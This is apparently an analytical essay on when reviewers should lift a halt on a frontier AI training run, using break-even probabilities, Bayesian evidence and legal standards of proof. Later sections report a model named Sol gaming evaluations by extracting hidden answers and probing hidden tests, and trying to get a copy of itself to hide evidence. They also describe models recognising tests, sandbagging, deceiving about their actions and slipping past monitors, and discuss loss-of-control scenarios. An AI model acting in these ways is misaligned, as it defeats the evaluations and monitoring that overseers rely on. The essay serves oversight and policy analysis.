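A reviewer needs to know how much risk a particular training run adds before the next review, and none of these figures measures that. As a crude conversion, a 75 per cent risk spread evenly over 18 months is about 21 per cent in any three months, while the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, spread over the rest of the century, is about one in 78,000. If the lives of 340 million Americans are valued at $10 million each, the lower risk implies an expected loss of $44 billion every three months. That covers all AI development, and one run would account for only part of it,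 but it is comparable with the $25 billion lost to delay in the earlier example. The higher risk implies an expected loss of about $700 trillion every three months, which is more than 20 years of US output. Nobody could pay that much, so a method based on what people pay to avoid small risks has little meaning at that size.

### Putting R together

For each kind of harm, R is the product of three numbers:

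R = *q* × *m* × *L*

Here *q* is the chance that a dangerous model starts to cause the harm, *m* is the chance that nobody catches it in time, and *L* is the size of the loss. The total is the sum over the different kinds of harm. The figures below are invented, except that the last loss is the value of all American lives at $10 million each:

| | Chance that harm starts | Chance that nobody catches it in time | Loss | Expected loss |
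|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contained incident** | 50% | 50% | $100 million | $25 million |
| **Large cyber or biological harm** | 2% | 25% | $1 trillion | $5 billion |
| **Irreversible loss of control** | 0.1% | 50% | $3,400 trillion | $1,700 billion |

Nearly all of R comes from the bottom row, and much of the disagreement about halts is over whether to include it. Without that row, R would be about $5 billion, well below the $25 billion lost to three months' delay. A pandemic as costly as Covid-19, at $13 trillion, would raise the middle row to $65 billion, more than the loss from delay. But a reviewer who rejects the bottom row and thinks large attacks unlikely could reasonably conclude that resuming dangerous training costs less than a halt.

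Better monitoring lowers *m*, and halving every figure in that column would halve R. If one monitor misses a fifth of harmful actions and a second, equally good monitor fails independently, the two together would miss only a twenty-fifth. If both have the same blind spots, the second adds almost nothing. A model trying to avoid detection would look for gaps like the ones OpenAI's summer reviewers found, so estimates of *m* based on a monitor's record with accidental misbehaviour may be too low for the bottom row.

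Being able to stop again also helps, if people can act before the harm is done. In September, the affected run continued for more than two hours after OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm. With a delay like that, people could stop an attack that took a day to develop, but not one that took an hour. A developer that stops one month into a three-month run avoids two-thirds of the risk if the danger builds up evenly, but much less if the danger comes from a sudden jump in ability early in the run.

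The table's totals are also correct only if a longer halt would eliminate the danger. If the developer will resume at the next review anyway, the halt reduces the risk only by as much as safety work does in the meantime. In Gan's scenario, a company that puts all its computing power into safety research halves the danger of a given model about every 2.9 months. R for a three-month review period would then be about half the total in the table. If the researchers learned nothing, the halt would merely postpone the catastrophe, and R would be far smaller.

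### Harm that nobody can undo

After a contained incident, people can repair the damage and make the next mistake less likely. OpenAI tightened its controls after the July break-in, so part of the money the break-in cost went toward better security. The total loss depends on how long the repair takes. A flaw that does $1 billion of damage a month causes a $3 billion loss if engineers take three months to fix it, and a $1 billion loss if they take one.

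None of this works once people have permanently lost control of AI. Growiec and Prettner expect that a system in control of major decisions would not let anyone switch it off or reprogram it, because that would stop it from achieving its goals. People could not then use what they learned from the mistake in a later review. If each of a hundred independent resumptions carries a 1 per cent chance of permanent loss of control, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them causes it. The benefits of the others would not give people back control.

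A halt that became a permanent ban would also be a very large loss, as Barnett argued, but people could still lift it. It therefore deserves less weight than a loss that no one can reverse, even where the forgone benefits are enormous.

The AI Futures Project concludes that assessors have to judge this kind of risk in advance, since checking afterwards is useless when one failure is irreversible. Monitoring can still lower the risk, but only by catching the steps before a loss of control, such as a model trying to get unmonitored access to its company's data centre. The group suggests that, before training starts, developers plan how they would respond to such an attempt, or to a model that turns out more capable than they expected. Developers would also need internal rules strong enough to make staff follow those plans. OpenAI lacked such rules in the weeks before July, when it failed to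 act on the warnings it had.

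## How sure must a reviewer be before lifting a halt?

Let *d* be the probability that the halted work is dangerous. Lifting the halt then has an expected loss of *d* × *R*, where R is the resumption loss, and keeping it has an expected loss of (1 − *d*) × *H*, where H is the halt loss. The reviewer should lift the halt when

*d* × *R* < (1 − *d*) × *H*

Adding *d* × *H* to both sides gives *d* × (*H* + *R*) < *H*, so the reviewer should lift when

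*d* < *H*/(*H* + *R*)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability of danger. It is 50 per cent if the two losses are equal, so the reviewer can lift the halt as soon as the work is more likely safe than dangerous. It falls to 5 per cent if R is 19 times H, and to 1 per cent if R is 99 times H.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a halt on safe work costs $10 billion a month and the next review is three months away, so H is $30 billion. Suppose also that resuming work on a dangerous model carries a 5 per cent chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, so R is $500 billion. The break-even probability of danger is 30/530, or 5.7 per cent. A reviewer should therefore lift the halt if they put the chance of danger at 4 per cent, but keep it if they put the chance at 8 per cent.

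If a dangerous model instead had a 50 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe, R would be $5 trillion and the break-even probability would fall from 5.7 to 0.6 per cent. The overall chance of catastrophe that the reviewer accepts would hardly change. It is at most 5.7 per cent of 5 per cent in the original case and 0.6 per cent of 50 per cent in this one. Both come to about 0.3 per cent, roughly H divided by the cost of the catastrophe. Two reviewers who define "dangerous" differently can therefore reach the same decision, as long as each uses one definition throughout.

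The risk of a rival taking the lead can raise the break-even probability. Suppose three more months of halt bring a 5 per cent chance that a rival takes a lead that costs the world $1 trillion. This adds $50 billion to H, bringing it to $80 billion, and raises the break-even probability from 5.7 to 13.8 per cent. If the rival would be just as likely to take that lead while a dangerous model stayed halted, the reviewer should also subtract $50 billion from R, which raises the break-even probability to 15.1 per cent.

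| | H | R | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous model has a 5% chance of causing the catastrophe** | $30 billion | $500 billion | 5.7% |
| **Dangerous model has a 50% chance** | $30 billion | $5 trillion | 0.6% |
| **5% chance, plus the possible loss to a rival** | $80 billion | $500 billion | 13.8% |
| **Mistake: all of AI's future value counted as H** | $4 trillion | $500 billion | 89% |
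| **Mistake: the whole catastrophe counted as R** | $30 billion | $10 trillion | 0.3% |

The bottom two rows show how each side of the argument can go wrong with the same facts. The decision concerns only the next three months, so H should exclude benefits that will still be available afterwards. Benefits of $10 billion a month are worth about $4 trillion today if they last indefinitely and the discount rate is 3 per cent. Nearly all of that would remain after the three months, and someone who counts it all as H would lift the halt even if the work was 85 per cent likely to be dangerous. R should reflect the 5 per cent chance that a dangerous model causes a catastrophe. Someone who counts the full $10 trillion as R sets a bar about 19 times too strict.

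The calculation should include these large sums, each multiplied by its probability. If one more extension created a 1 per cent chance that the halt would never end, that chance would add about $40 billion to H and raise the break-even probability to 12.3 per cent.

A reviewer will also be unsure of H and R. The earlier estimates for a halt that delays a tenth of AI's contribution ranged from $2 billion to $34 billion a month. With R at $500 billion, that range gives a break-even probability of between 1.2 and 17 per cent. When R is uncertain, the reviewer should average the possible losses before calculating the break-even probability. If R is equally likely to be $50 billion or $5 trillion, the average is about $2.5 trillion and the break-even probability is 1.2 per cent. Calculating a break-even probability for each value and averaging the two would give 19 per cent, which is far too lenient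 because it gives the larger loss too little weight.

### How much risk would people alive today accept?

The example puts a price on a catastrophe without asking whose losses count. Nick Bostrom considers only people who are alive now. In a simple model, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine improves so much that everyone has the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching with a failure risk of *x* raises life expectancy when

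(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97 per cent. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because 170,000 people already die every day.

The 97 per cent limit depends on the choice being now or never, and on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. With Bostrom's medium discount rate of 3 per cent, the same comparison gives a limit of about 44 per cent.

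A reviewer who can wait should accept much less risk. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research reduces the risk of failure by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying at a rate of 2.5 per cent a year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly fall in risk saves more people than die while they wait. If the risk is 50 per cent and falls by a twentieth each year, a year's wait cuts it by 2.5 percentage points. The wait costs about 1.25 points, because 2.5 per cent of people die and only half of them would have survived the launch. So it is better to wait. The gain and the cost balance when the risk reaches

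(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the death rate before the launch, *m*₁ is the much lower rate after a successful one, and *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. The table applies this formula with no discounting:

| Yearly fall in risk | Highest risk at which to launch | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 97% | None |
| **1%** | 69% | None |
| **5%** | 32% | 8.8 years |
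| **20%** | 9.8% | 7.3 years |
| **50%** | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| **90%** | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

The 97 per cent figure therefore applies only if waiting does not reduce the risk. If safety research halved the risk every 2.9 months, as in Gan's scenario, the highest acceptable risk would be about 0.8 per cent. If a three-month halt would remove the risk completely, Bostrom's figures imply that people should accept the halt unless the risk is already below about 0.6 per cent. That is close to the stricter thresholds in the worked example, although Bostrom's calculation is based on life expectancy and the example's is based on money.

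Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of AGI exists, because researchers can then study that system directly. He expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly rapid progress, and then a slowdown. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. This favours halting a finished and very capable model over halting the training of its weaker predecessors, but only if the developer can contain the finished model while researchers study it.

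He also lists ways a pause could backfire. If a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse to pause later when it would help. An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, and the powers needed to enforce a pause could outlast it. These risks could add to H, though he doesn't estimate by how much. He finds a pause more attractive when a leading developer uses up part of its own lead, because such a pause ends naturally once a competitor catches up. He writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

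### Is great wealth worth the risk?

Longer lives account for nearly all of Bostrom's result. If AI mainly made people richer, the acceptable risk would depend on how much they valued the extra money. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when society should keep using a technology that speeds up growth but might cause extinction. The figures here come from the working-paper version, Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*.

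Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1 per cent chance of losing that year is as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption. This is less than the 10 per cent gain, so using AI is worthwhile. At a 2 per cent risk, the equivalent loss is 12 per cent, which is more than the gain, so society should stop using AI at once.

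Even at the lower risk, society should eventually stop, because life becomes more valuable as people get richer. How soon depends on risk aversion, as in Growiec and Prettner's model. If risk aversion is 1, people should continue for 40 years, by which time they would be 55 times richer and would have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption would be 57 per cent higher and they would have taken a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

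Jones also considers a single extinction risk that society faces once, at the moment it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking:

| Risk aversion | Growth rises to 10% a year | Growth rises to 10% and death rates halve | Consumption becomes infinite at once | Consumption becomes infinite and death rates halve |
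|---|---|---|---|---|
| **About 1** | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| **2** | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| **3** | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk, because welfare is already near its ceiling. Halving the death rate would justify a much larger risk, because a longer life doesn't have the same ceiling and people can weigh it directly against the risk of dying. A claim about lives saved therefore deserves more weight than a claim about growth, but it also needs better evidence, since a new model that might speed up drug discovery is still far from one that halves the death rate.

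Like Bostrom's 97 per cent, these limits come from a choice between adopting AI and never adopting it. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until safety research can reduce the risk no further, and only then to apply limits like these. Houlden (2024), in a post for effective altruists titled *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, added pauses to Jones's model. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, which had selected the best pause within a limited range instead of the best overall. With the corrected code, some pause was the best choice in certain cases, so results about when to wait can evidently depend on small details of a calculation.

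### Future generations and consent

Critics of Bostrom's paper object most strongly that it leaves out people not yet born. Bostrom notes that his risk figure can also be read as the expected share of people who die. In terms of life expectancy, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to killing 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because the second leaves survivors who could have children and rebuild.

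A defender could reply that deliberately killing people is wrong in a way that running a shared risk isn't, even when the expected number of deaths is the same. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't help with the missing generations. Counting only the interests of living people doesn't help either, because living people care about what happens after they die. Many want their grandchildren to have good lives, and most would presumably be sorry to learn that humanity would end soon after their own deaths. How much they care is less clear. Governments plan to store nuclear waste safely for centuries, but they also run up debts for later taxpayers to repay, and they spend much more on present needs than on the distant future.

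Counting future generations usually lowers the break-even probability, because a three-month delay would barely affect people living centuries from now, whereas extinction would mean they never exist. In an earlier paper, Bostrom showed that very long delays could be worthwhile on this view if they made extinction less likely. If the catastrophe in the worked example were human extinction, and counting later generations made it ten times as bad, R would rise to $5 trillion and the break-even probability would fall from 5.7 to 0.6 per cent.

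Jones found an exception when he gave the future more weight and assumed that AI would halve the death rate. The highest acceptable risk then rose above 90 per cent, because later generations would also live longer. But this result again compares having AI with never having it. If a halt only delays these longer lives by three months, nearly all future people will still have them, so concern for the future remains a reason to wait when waiting makes AI safer.

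The surgery comparison is also weak because a patient chooses to have the operation, whereas a developer that resumes dangerous training risks the lives of billions of people who have not agreed to it. No single level of risk would suit all of them. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor would generally gain from an earlier launch, while healthy, comfortable people have more to lose. Some people wouldn't want to live for 1,400 years, for religious or other reasons.

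People who die while waiting for a cure have not consented to the halt either, so consent can't by itself show that the halt should continue. But it does affect who should choose the values of H and R, and is a reason not to leave that choice to a company that profits from resuming. It may also justify a limit on risk in addition to the break-even rule. People let drivers and airlines impose risks on strangers without each stranger's consent, partly because those risks are tiny and nearly everyone benefits from transport. A large risk of killing everyone is hard to defend that way, whatever the expected benefits.

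### What courts require

Courts also use standards of proof to choose between two kinds of mistake. In most American civil cases, the plaintiff has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, while in criminal cases the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) quotes the usual explanation, which is that mistakes in either direction are about equally bad in a civil case, but convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

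A fixed standard of proof is therefore a break-even rule with the ratio of losses already filled in. The percentages below are rough, since courts don't normally put a number on their standards:

| Standard | Certainty required | Ratio of losses that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Preponderance of the evidence** | More than 50% | Both mistakes equally bad |
| **Clear and convincing evidence** | About 75% | One mistake three times as bad |
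| **Beyond reasonable doubt** | About 95% | One mistake 19 times as bad |

In the worked example, the reviewer needs to be at least 94.3 per cent sure that the work is safe, which is close to the criminal standard. That rises to 99.4 per cent if a dangerous model has a 50 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe, and falls to 86.2 per cent if the harm of halting includes the possible loss to a rival. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, argues that the civil standard makes more sense as a ratio between two probabilities than as a fixed 50 per cent. The break-even rule also works as a ratio, since the reviewer can lift the halt when the odds of danger, *d*/(1 − *d*), are below *H*/*R*, which is 6 to 100 in the worked example.

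Kaplow thinks the usual reasons for these standards are weak. High stakes, for instance, do not justify a strict standard if they make both mistakes worse by the same factor. In the AI example, if H and R both grew tenfold, the bar would still be 5.7 per cent, so a reviewer who wants a stricter one has to show that R has grown more than H. Kaplow also points out that a fixed standard would be strange in medicine, because no sensible doctor would operate whenever a diagnosis was more than 50 per cent likely, without asking what the operation could achieve or what harm it could do to a healthy patient.

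His larger objection is that a standard of proof changes what people do before any case reaches court. A lower standard deters more crime, but it also discourages harmless conduct that a court might mistake for crime. The best standard depends on the size of these two effects, which may have little to do with the probability that a particular defendant is guilty. A stricter standard can even lead to more mistaken punishments, because if it weakens deterrence, more crimes lead to more investigations, and more innocent people come under suspicion.

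Kaplow makes an exception for decisions about future conduct, such as whether to approve a drug or license a nuclear plant. He argues that officials should make these decisions by weighing the likely harms and benefits, much as a doctor would. Lifting a halt is mainly a decision of this kind, so the break-even rule is a reasonable starting point. But developers will know the rule in advance, and those who expect a long halt may avoid the tests that could lead to one.

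A stricter bar for lifting a halt could leave more dangerous models in training if it discourages developers from testing. In an invented example, developers under a lenient bar report 100 models that may be dangerous, and reviewers wrongly lift the halt on four that are. A stricter bar reduces the four to one, but it also leads developers to leave ten models untested. If half of those ten are dangerous, six dangerous models are in training instead of four. The problem is most serious where a company decides for itself whether its models have crossed a danger threshold, as OpenAI does. Requiring outside testing would reduce the problem, because developers could no longer avoid a halt by not testing.

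A strict standard for lifting a halt can also improve developers' behaviour. A developer that expects to need strong evidence of safety has a reason to build safeguards before a halt begins. And if preparing a request to lift a halt is expensive, developers with weak evidence may not bother to make one. The requests the reviewer receives would then concern safer models on average, so the reviewer should start from a lower probability of danger.

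### Precaution and fixed error rates

Governments often use the precautionary principle when scientists can't yet tell whether something is dangerous. The principle has more than twenty definitions, and *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) sorts the main ones by strictness. Under the weak version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version, from a 1998 conference, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, and doesn't mention cost. The strictest version bans an activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

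The weak version is compatible with the break-even rule, because it lets a reviewer keep a halt without proof of danger but still requires the reviewer to consider the harm the halt does. The strictest version requires the reviewer to be 100 per cent sure of safety, which makes sense only if H is zero or R is infinite. PauseAI's demand for "provably safe AI" comes close to this strictest version.

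Industry groups have promoted an innovation principle in response. Under its weak form, regulators must take full account of how a restriction would affect innovation, which amounts to including H. Under its strongest form, they should allow new technology unless somebody makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of the precautionary and innovation principles are compatible because both come down to comparing the losses from the two mistakes. The strong forms conflict because each treats one kind of loss as one that no benefit could outweigh.

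Scientists commonly use a different rule, which fixes the rate of one kind of error in advance. Under the usual 5 per cent convention, a reviewer who starts by assuming that a model is safe keeps the halt only if no more than one safe model in 20 would score at least as badly on the test. This keeps at most 5 per cent of safe models halted, but it doesn't limit the share of dangerous models that resume training, and it doesn't depend on H, R or how common dangerous models are.

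To see what this can cost, suppose that 1,000 halts come up for review and that 100 of the models are dangerous. A test gives each model a danger score, and dangerous models score two standard deviations higher than safe ones on average, so the test is good but not perfect. H is $30 billion and R is $500 billion, as in the worked example.

| Rule | Safe models kept halted, out of 900 | Dangerous models released, out of 100 | Average loss per review |
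|---|---|---|---|
| **Lift every halt** | 0 | 100 | $50 billion |
| **Keep every halt** | 900 | 0 | $27 billion |
| **Keep 5% of safe models halted** | 45 | 36 | $19 billion |
| **Use the break-even probability** | 220 | 10 | $11 billion |

The break-even rule halts almost five times as many safe models as the 5 per cent rule does, but its average loss is much smaller because it releases far fewer dangerous models. A model that only just passes the 5 per cent rule has a 29 per cent chance of being dangerous, compared with 5.7 per cent for one that only just passes the break-even rule.

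The 5 per cent error rate is the probability of a bad test result if the model is safe, whereas the 5.7 per cent bar applies to the probability that the model is dangerous once the reviewer has seen the result. The two are easy to confuse, and Kaplow (2024) treats the distinction as central to understanding legal decision rules.

### When evidence stops mattering

A test is useful only if some realistic result would change the reviewer's decision. When R is enormous compared with H, there may be no such result. Suppose a dangerous model had a 10 per cent chance of killing all Americans, a loss valued earlier at $3,400 trillion, so that R was $340 trillion. With the same test and the same share of dangerous models as before, only about one safe model in 200 would score well enough for the reviewer to lift the halt, so there would be little point in running the test. There would be equally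 little point if H were enormous compared with R, because the reviewer would lift almost every halt.

Kaivanto shows that a weak test has the same effect at more ordinary losses. If R is again $500 billion, but dangerous models score only a fifth of a standard deviation higher than safe ones, about one safe model in 700 would pass. A good score on such a test is nearly as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one, so it barely changes the reviewer's opinion. When a developer complains that no evidence would satisfy the reviewer, it may be right, but its own weak tests may be the cause.

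The rule is useless if any outcome counts as an infinite loss. If only R is infinite, the break-even probability is zero and no halt can ever end, because no test can reduce the chance of danger to exactly zero. But keeping the halt could also lead to extinction, for example if a less careful rival took the lead or a pandemic struck that better AI could have stopped. However small these chances are, multiplying them by an infinite loss makes H infinite too, and the reviewer can no longer compare H with R. For evidence to affect the decision, the reviewer has to put a finite value on even the worst outcome.

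Distrust of safety tests can also make their results irrelevant. Someone who believes the tests reveal nothing can only go by their own estimates of the danger and the losses. Kaivanto expects such people to split into two camps, one demanding an end to all restrictions on AI and the other demanding a shutdown. Another favourable result from a test they distrust would change few minds in either camp.

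## How much evidence makes a reviewer that sure?

A reviewer starts with an estimate of the danger and revises it as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for doing this, is easiest to use with odds. If a model is 30 per cent likely to be dangerous, the odds of safety are 70 to 30, or about 2.3. After a test result,

new odds of safety = old odds of safety × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is if the model is safe than if it is dangerous. A result that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change a reviewer's mind. A result with a ratio below 1 is evidence of danger.

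The likelihood ratio a reviewer needs from the evidence is the odds of safety they must reach divided by the odds they start with. In the worked example, training can resume only if the chance of danger is no more than 5.7 per cent, which requires odds of safety of about 16.7. A reviewer who starts with odds of 2.3 therefore needs a likelihood ratio of about 7. The stricter limit of 0.6 per cent requires odds of about 167 and a ratio of about 71.

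| Starting probability of danger | Ratio needed for the 5.7% bar | Ratio needed for the 0.6% bar |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 1.9 | 19 |
| **30%** | 7.1 | 71 |
| **50%** | 17 | 167 |

Two reviewers can agree about every test and still disagree about the halt if one started at 10 per cent and the other at 50. Writing down their starting figures before the retest helps, because afterwards they may be tempted to choose figures that give the answer they prefer.

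### Retesting the model

Suppose a safe model passes a retest 90 per cent of the time and a dangerous one passes 20 per cent of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The reviewer can multiply the ratios from several tests if the tests are independent, meaning that for a model known to be safe, or known to be dangerous, one result doesn't change the probability of the next. Two passes then give a ratio of about 20, and three give about 91.

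A failure has a ratio of 0.1/0.8, or one-eighth, so it lowers the odds that the model is safe by more than a pass raises them. After one failure, the model would need three passes instead of two to meet the 5.7 per cent bar.

Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the tests can't detect this kind of danger at all. In that case a dangerous model passes as often as a safe one. After *n* passes, the likelihood ratio is

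1/(0.1 + 0.9 × (0.2/0.9)ⁿ)

The second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero as the passes accumulate, but the 0.1 stays, so the ratio can never exceed 10.

| Passes in a row | Ratio if the tests are independent | Remaining danger | Ratio with a 10% chance of a blind spot | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 4.5 | 8.7% | 3.3 | 11% |
| **2** | 20 | 2.1% | 6.9 | 5.8% |
| **3** | 91 | 0.5% | 9.1 | 4.5% |
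| **10** | 3.4 million | One in 8 million | Just under 10 | 4.1% |

Allowing for the possible blind spot, two passes narrowly miss the 5.7 per cent bar and three meet it, but no number of passes meets the 0.6 per cent bar. Repeating the test could meet that bar only if the chance of a blind spot were below about 1.4 per cent, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that confident in a single kind of test.

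Adding a different kind of test helps far more than repeating the same one. Suppose two designs each have a 10 per cent chance of a blind spot, and the blind spots are unrelated. Three passes on each design give a ratio of about 83, which is enough for the stricter bar, while six passes on one design give just under 10. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that both designs miss the same danger, the ratio can't exceed 20, however many tests the model passes.

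The pass rates are uncertain too. To measure how often dangerous models pass, testers need models they already know are dangerous, and few exist. If two out of ten such models passed, the best estimate would be 20 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 56 per cent. At 56 per cent, a pass would have a ratio of only 1.6.

### Why tests tend to fail together

One cause is weak elicitation, the failure to bring out what a model can do. If the testers never find the right prompt or tool, every repeat of the test will understate the model's ability in the same way. The remedy is to change the method, for instance by briefly training the model on the task. The AI Futures Project recommends such training to catch companies that deliberately make a model underperform. It also recommends automated auditors that search a company's research for signs that it trained the model to underperform.

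A model that recognises a test can also behave well just for the test. Suppose a dangerous model recognises half of its tests and acts as a safe model would in those. Its pass rate rises from 20 to 55 per cent, so a safe model is only 1.6 times as likely to pass as the dangerous one, down from 4.5 times. If the model recognises tests at random, the reviewer can compensate by running more tests, and four passes would just meet the 5.7 per cent bar. But more tests of the same design provide no further evidence if the model has learned to recognise that design.

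Models' recognition of tests is already a practical problem. METR (2026) observed a good deal of reasoning about the test environment when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI's September guidelines for training recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and setting levels that block further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that reward it, so that the model doesn't learn to disguise its thinking.

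OpenAI's own monitoring caught its model Sol misbehaving, including by trying to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found this somewhat reassuring, since monitors that catch such behaviour would probably catch worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. A clean record may therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1 unless somebody can rule out that the model is evading detection. METR says ruling that out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

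Tests with the same design can miss the same risks even when different people run them. The AI Futures Project would take a weighted average of several outside assessors' risk estimates. Averaging reduces the effect of errors that assessors make independently, but if they all rely on the same tasks, the average will still contain any error those tasks produce. Agreement among five such assessors may be little stronger evidence than one assessor's estimate.

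Some pairs of safeguards provide only one check against missed problems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's monitoring, which begins with classifiers that read the model's internal activity at every step. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. The investigators can weed out false alarms, but they can't catch what the classifiers don't flag.

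### Three readings for one model

METR's evaluation of Sol shows how much a result can depend on scoring. METR measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

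Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another it used its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon under three ways of treating these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
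| **Count it as failure, METR's usual method** | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| **Discard those attempts** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| **Count it as success** | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range where the test is reliable.

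If a halt had depended on a threshold of 40 hours, a reviewer could have lifted or kept it by choosing a row of the table. Running the same tasks again would not have helped, because the disagreement is over what counts as success. How to score a cheat depends on the harm in question. It is a failure if the threshold concerns honest software work, but if the threshold concerns cyberattacks, getting into files that the testers meant to keep hidden is part of the dangerous ability, and scoring it as a failure would make the model look safer than it is. Testers should therefore settle the scoring rule before they see the results.

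METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, which suggested that Sol was not far beyond existing models. That conclusion is reasonable and probably right, but much of the evidence for it came from the developer.

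### Matching the evidence to the claim

Someone asking to lift a halt might claim that the model lacks the capability, that safeguards now suffice, or that the threshold was set wrongly. Strong evidence for one of these claims can be irrelevant to another.

| Evidence | What it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Error in the original test** | The finding has lost its basis | Does not show that the model is safe |
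| **Independent replication** | The model lacks the capability | New testers may repeat the old mistakes |
| **Comparison with available models** | The capability adds little risk, so the threshold is too strict | Small differences between models add up |
| **Safety case** | Safeguards now suffice | One false claim can undermine the whole argument |

Finding an error in the original test can matter more than several retests. Suppose the reviewer put the danger at 5 per cent before the test, and the model's failure raised that to 30 per cent. If the test turns out to be worthless, the estimate goes back to 5 per cent. Without any new evidence of safety, that is just below the 5.7 per cent bar, but it is still far above the 0.6 per cent one.

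The error has to be serious enough to make the result meaningless, though, and correcting it can strengthen a finding, as it did when OpenAI rebuilt its cyber test for Astra. Developers also have more reason to look for errors in tests their models fail, so a reviewer should ask them to scrutinize the tests their models pass just as closely.

Replication is most useful when the new team chooses its own tasks and methods and has enough access to test the model's full abilities. METR had access to Sol's raw reasoning and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. A team that can use only the public product might mistake a refusal for inability.

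Comparing a new model with an existing one works best when the existing model is widely available and people have used it long enough to reveal any serious harm. METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, a "low-risk incremental improvement" on models it had already assessed. It found no change in the model's design, training incentives or access that would matter for risk, and estimated its time horizon at about 2 hours 42 minutes. This approach is sound for a single step, but small changes can add up to a large one. Even METR's lowest time-horizon estimate for Sol was about four times its estimate for Codex-Max, so reviewers should compare each new model with a fixed earlier model as well as with the previous one.

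A safety case is the natural evidence for the claim that safeguards suffice. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, so a company would also have to explain why its system is safe enough to train. A case for offline training provides little evidence about the safety of training with internet access, and OpenAI's September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of the finished model.

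The structure of the argument affects how sure a reviewer can be. Suppose a safety case depends on five independent claims, all of which must be true, and the reviewer is 95 per cent sure of each. The chance that all five are true is 77 per cent. To be 94.3 per cent sure that the work is safe, as the 5.7 per cent bar requires, the reviewer would have to be nearly 99 per cent sure of each claim. The reviewer can be less sure of each protection if any one of several would be enough, as with two monitors that have different blind spots.

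During training, OpenAI relies more on containment and monitoring than on a model's good behaviour, because it is less certain of that behaviour at this stage. A safety case for resuming training should do the same, and it should not depend on the model's own account of what it did. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes press reports that the unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. Thezvi thought that fully following OpenAI's guidelines would be far better than current practice, but he wasn't sure it would be enough.

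### When the developer reports its own results

Most of this evidence comes from companies that gain if training resumes. It can still be good evidence, but the reviewer has to ask what results the company would have shown if the model were dangerous.

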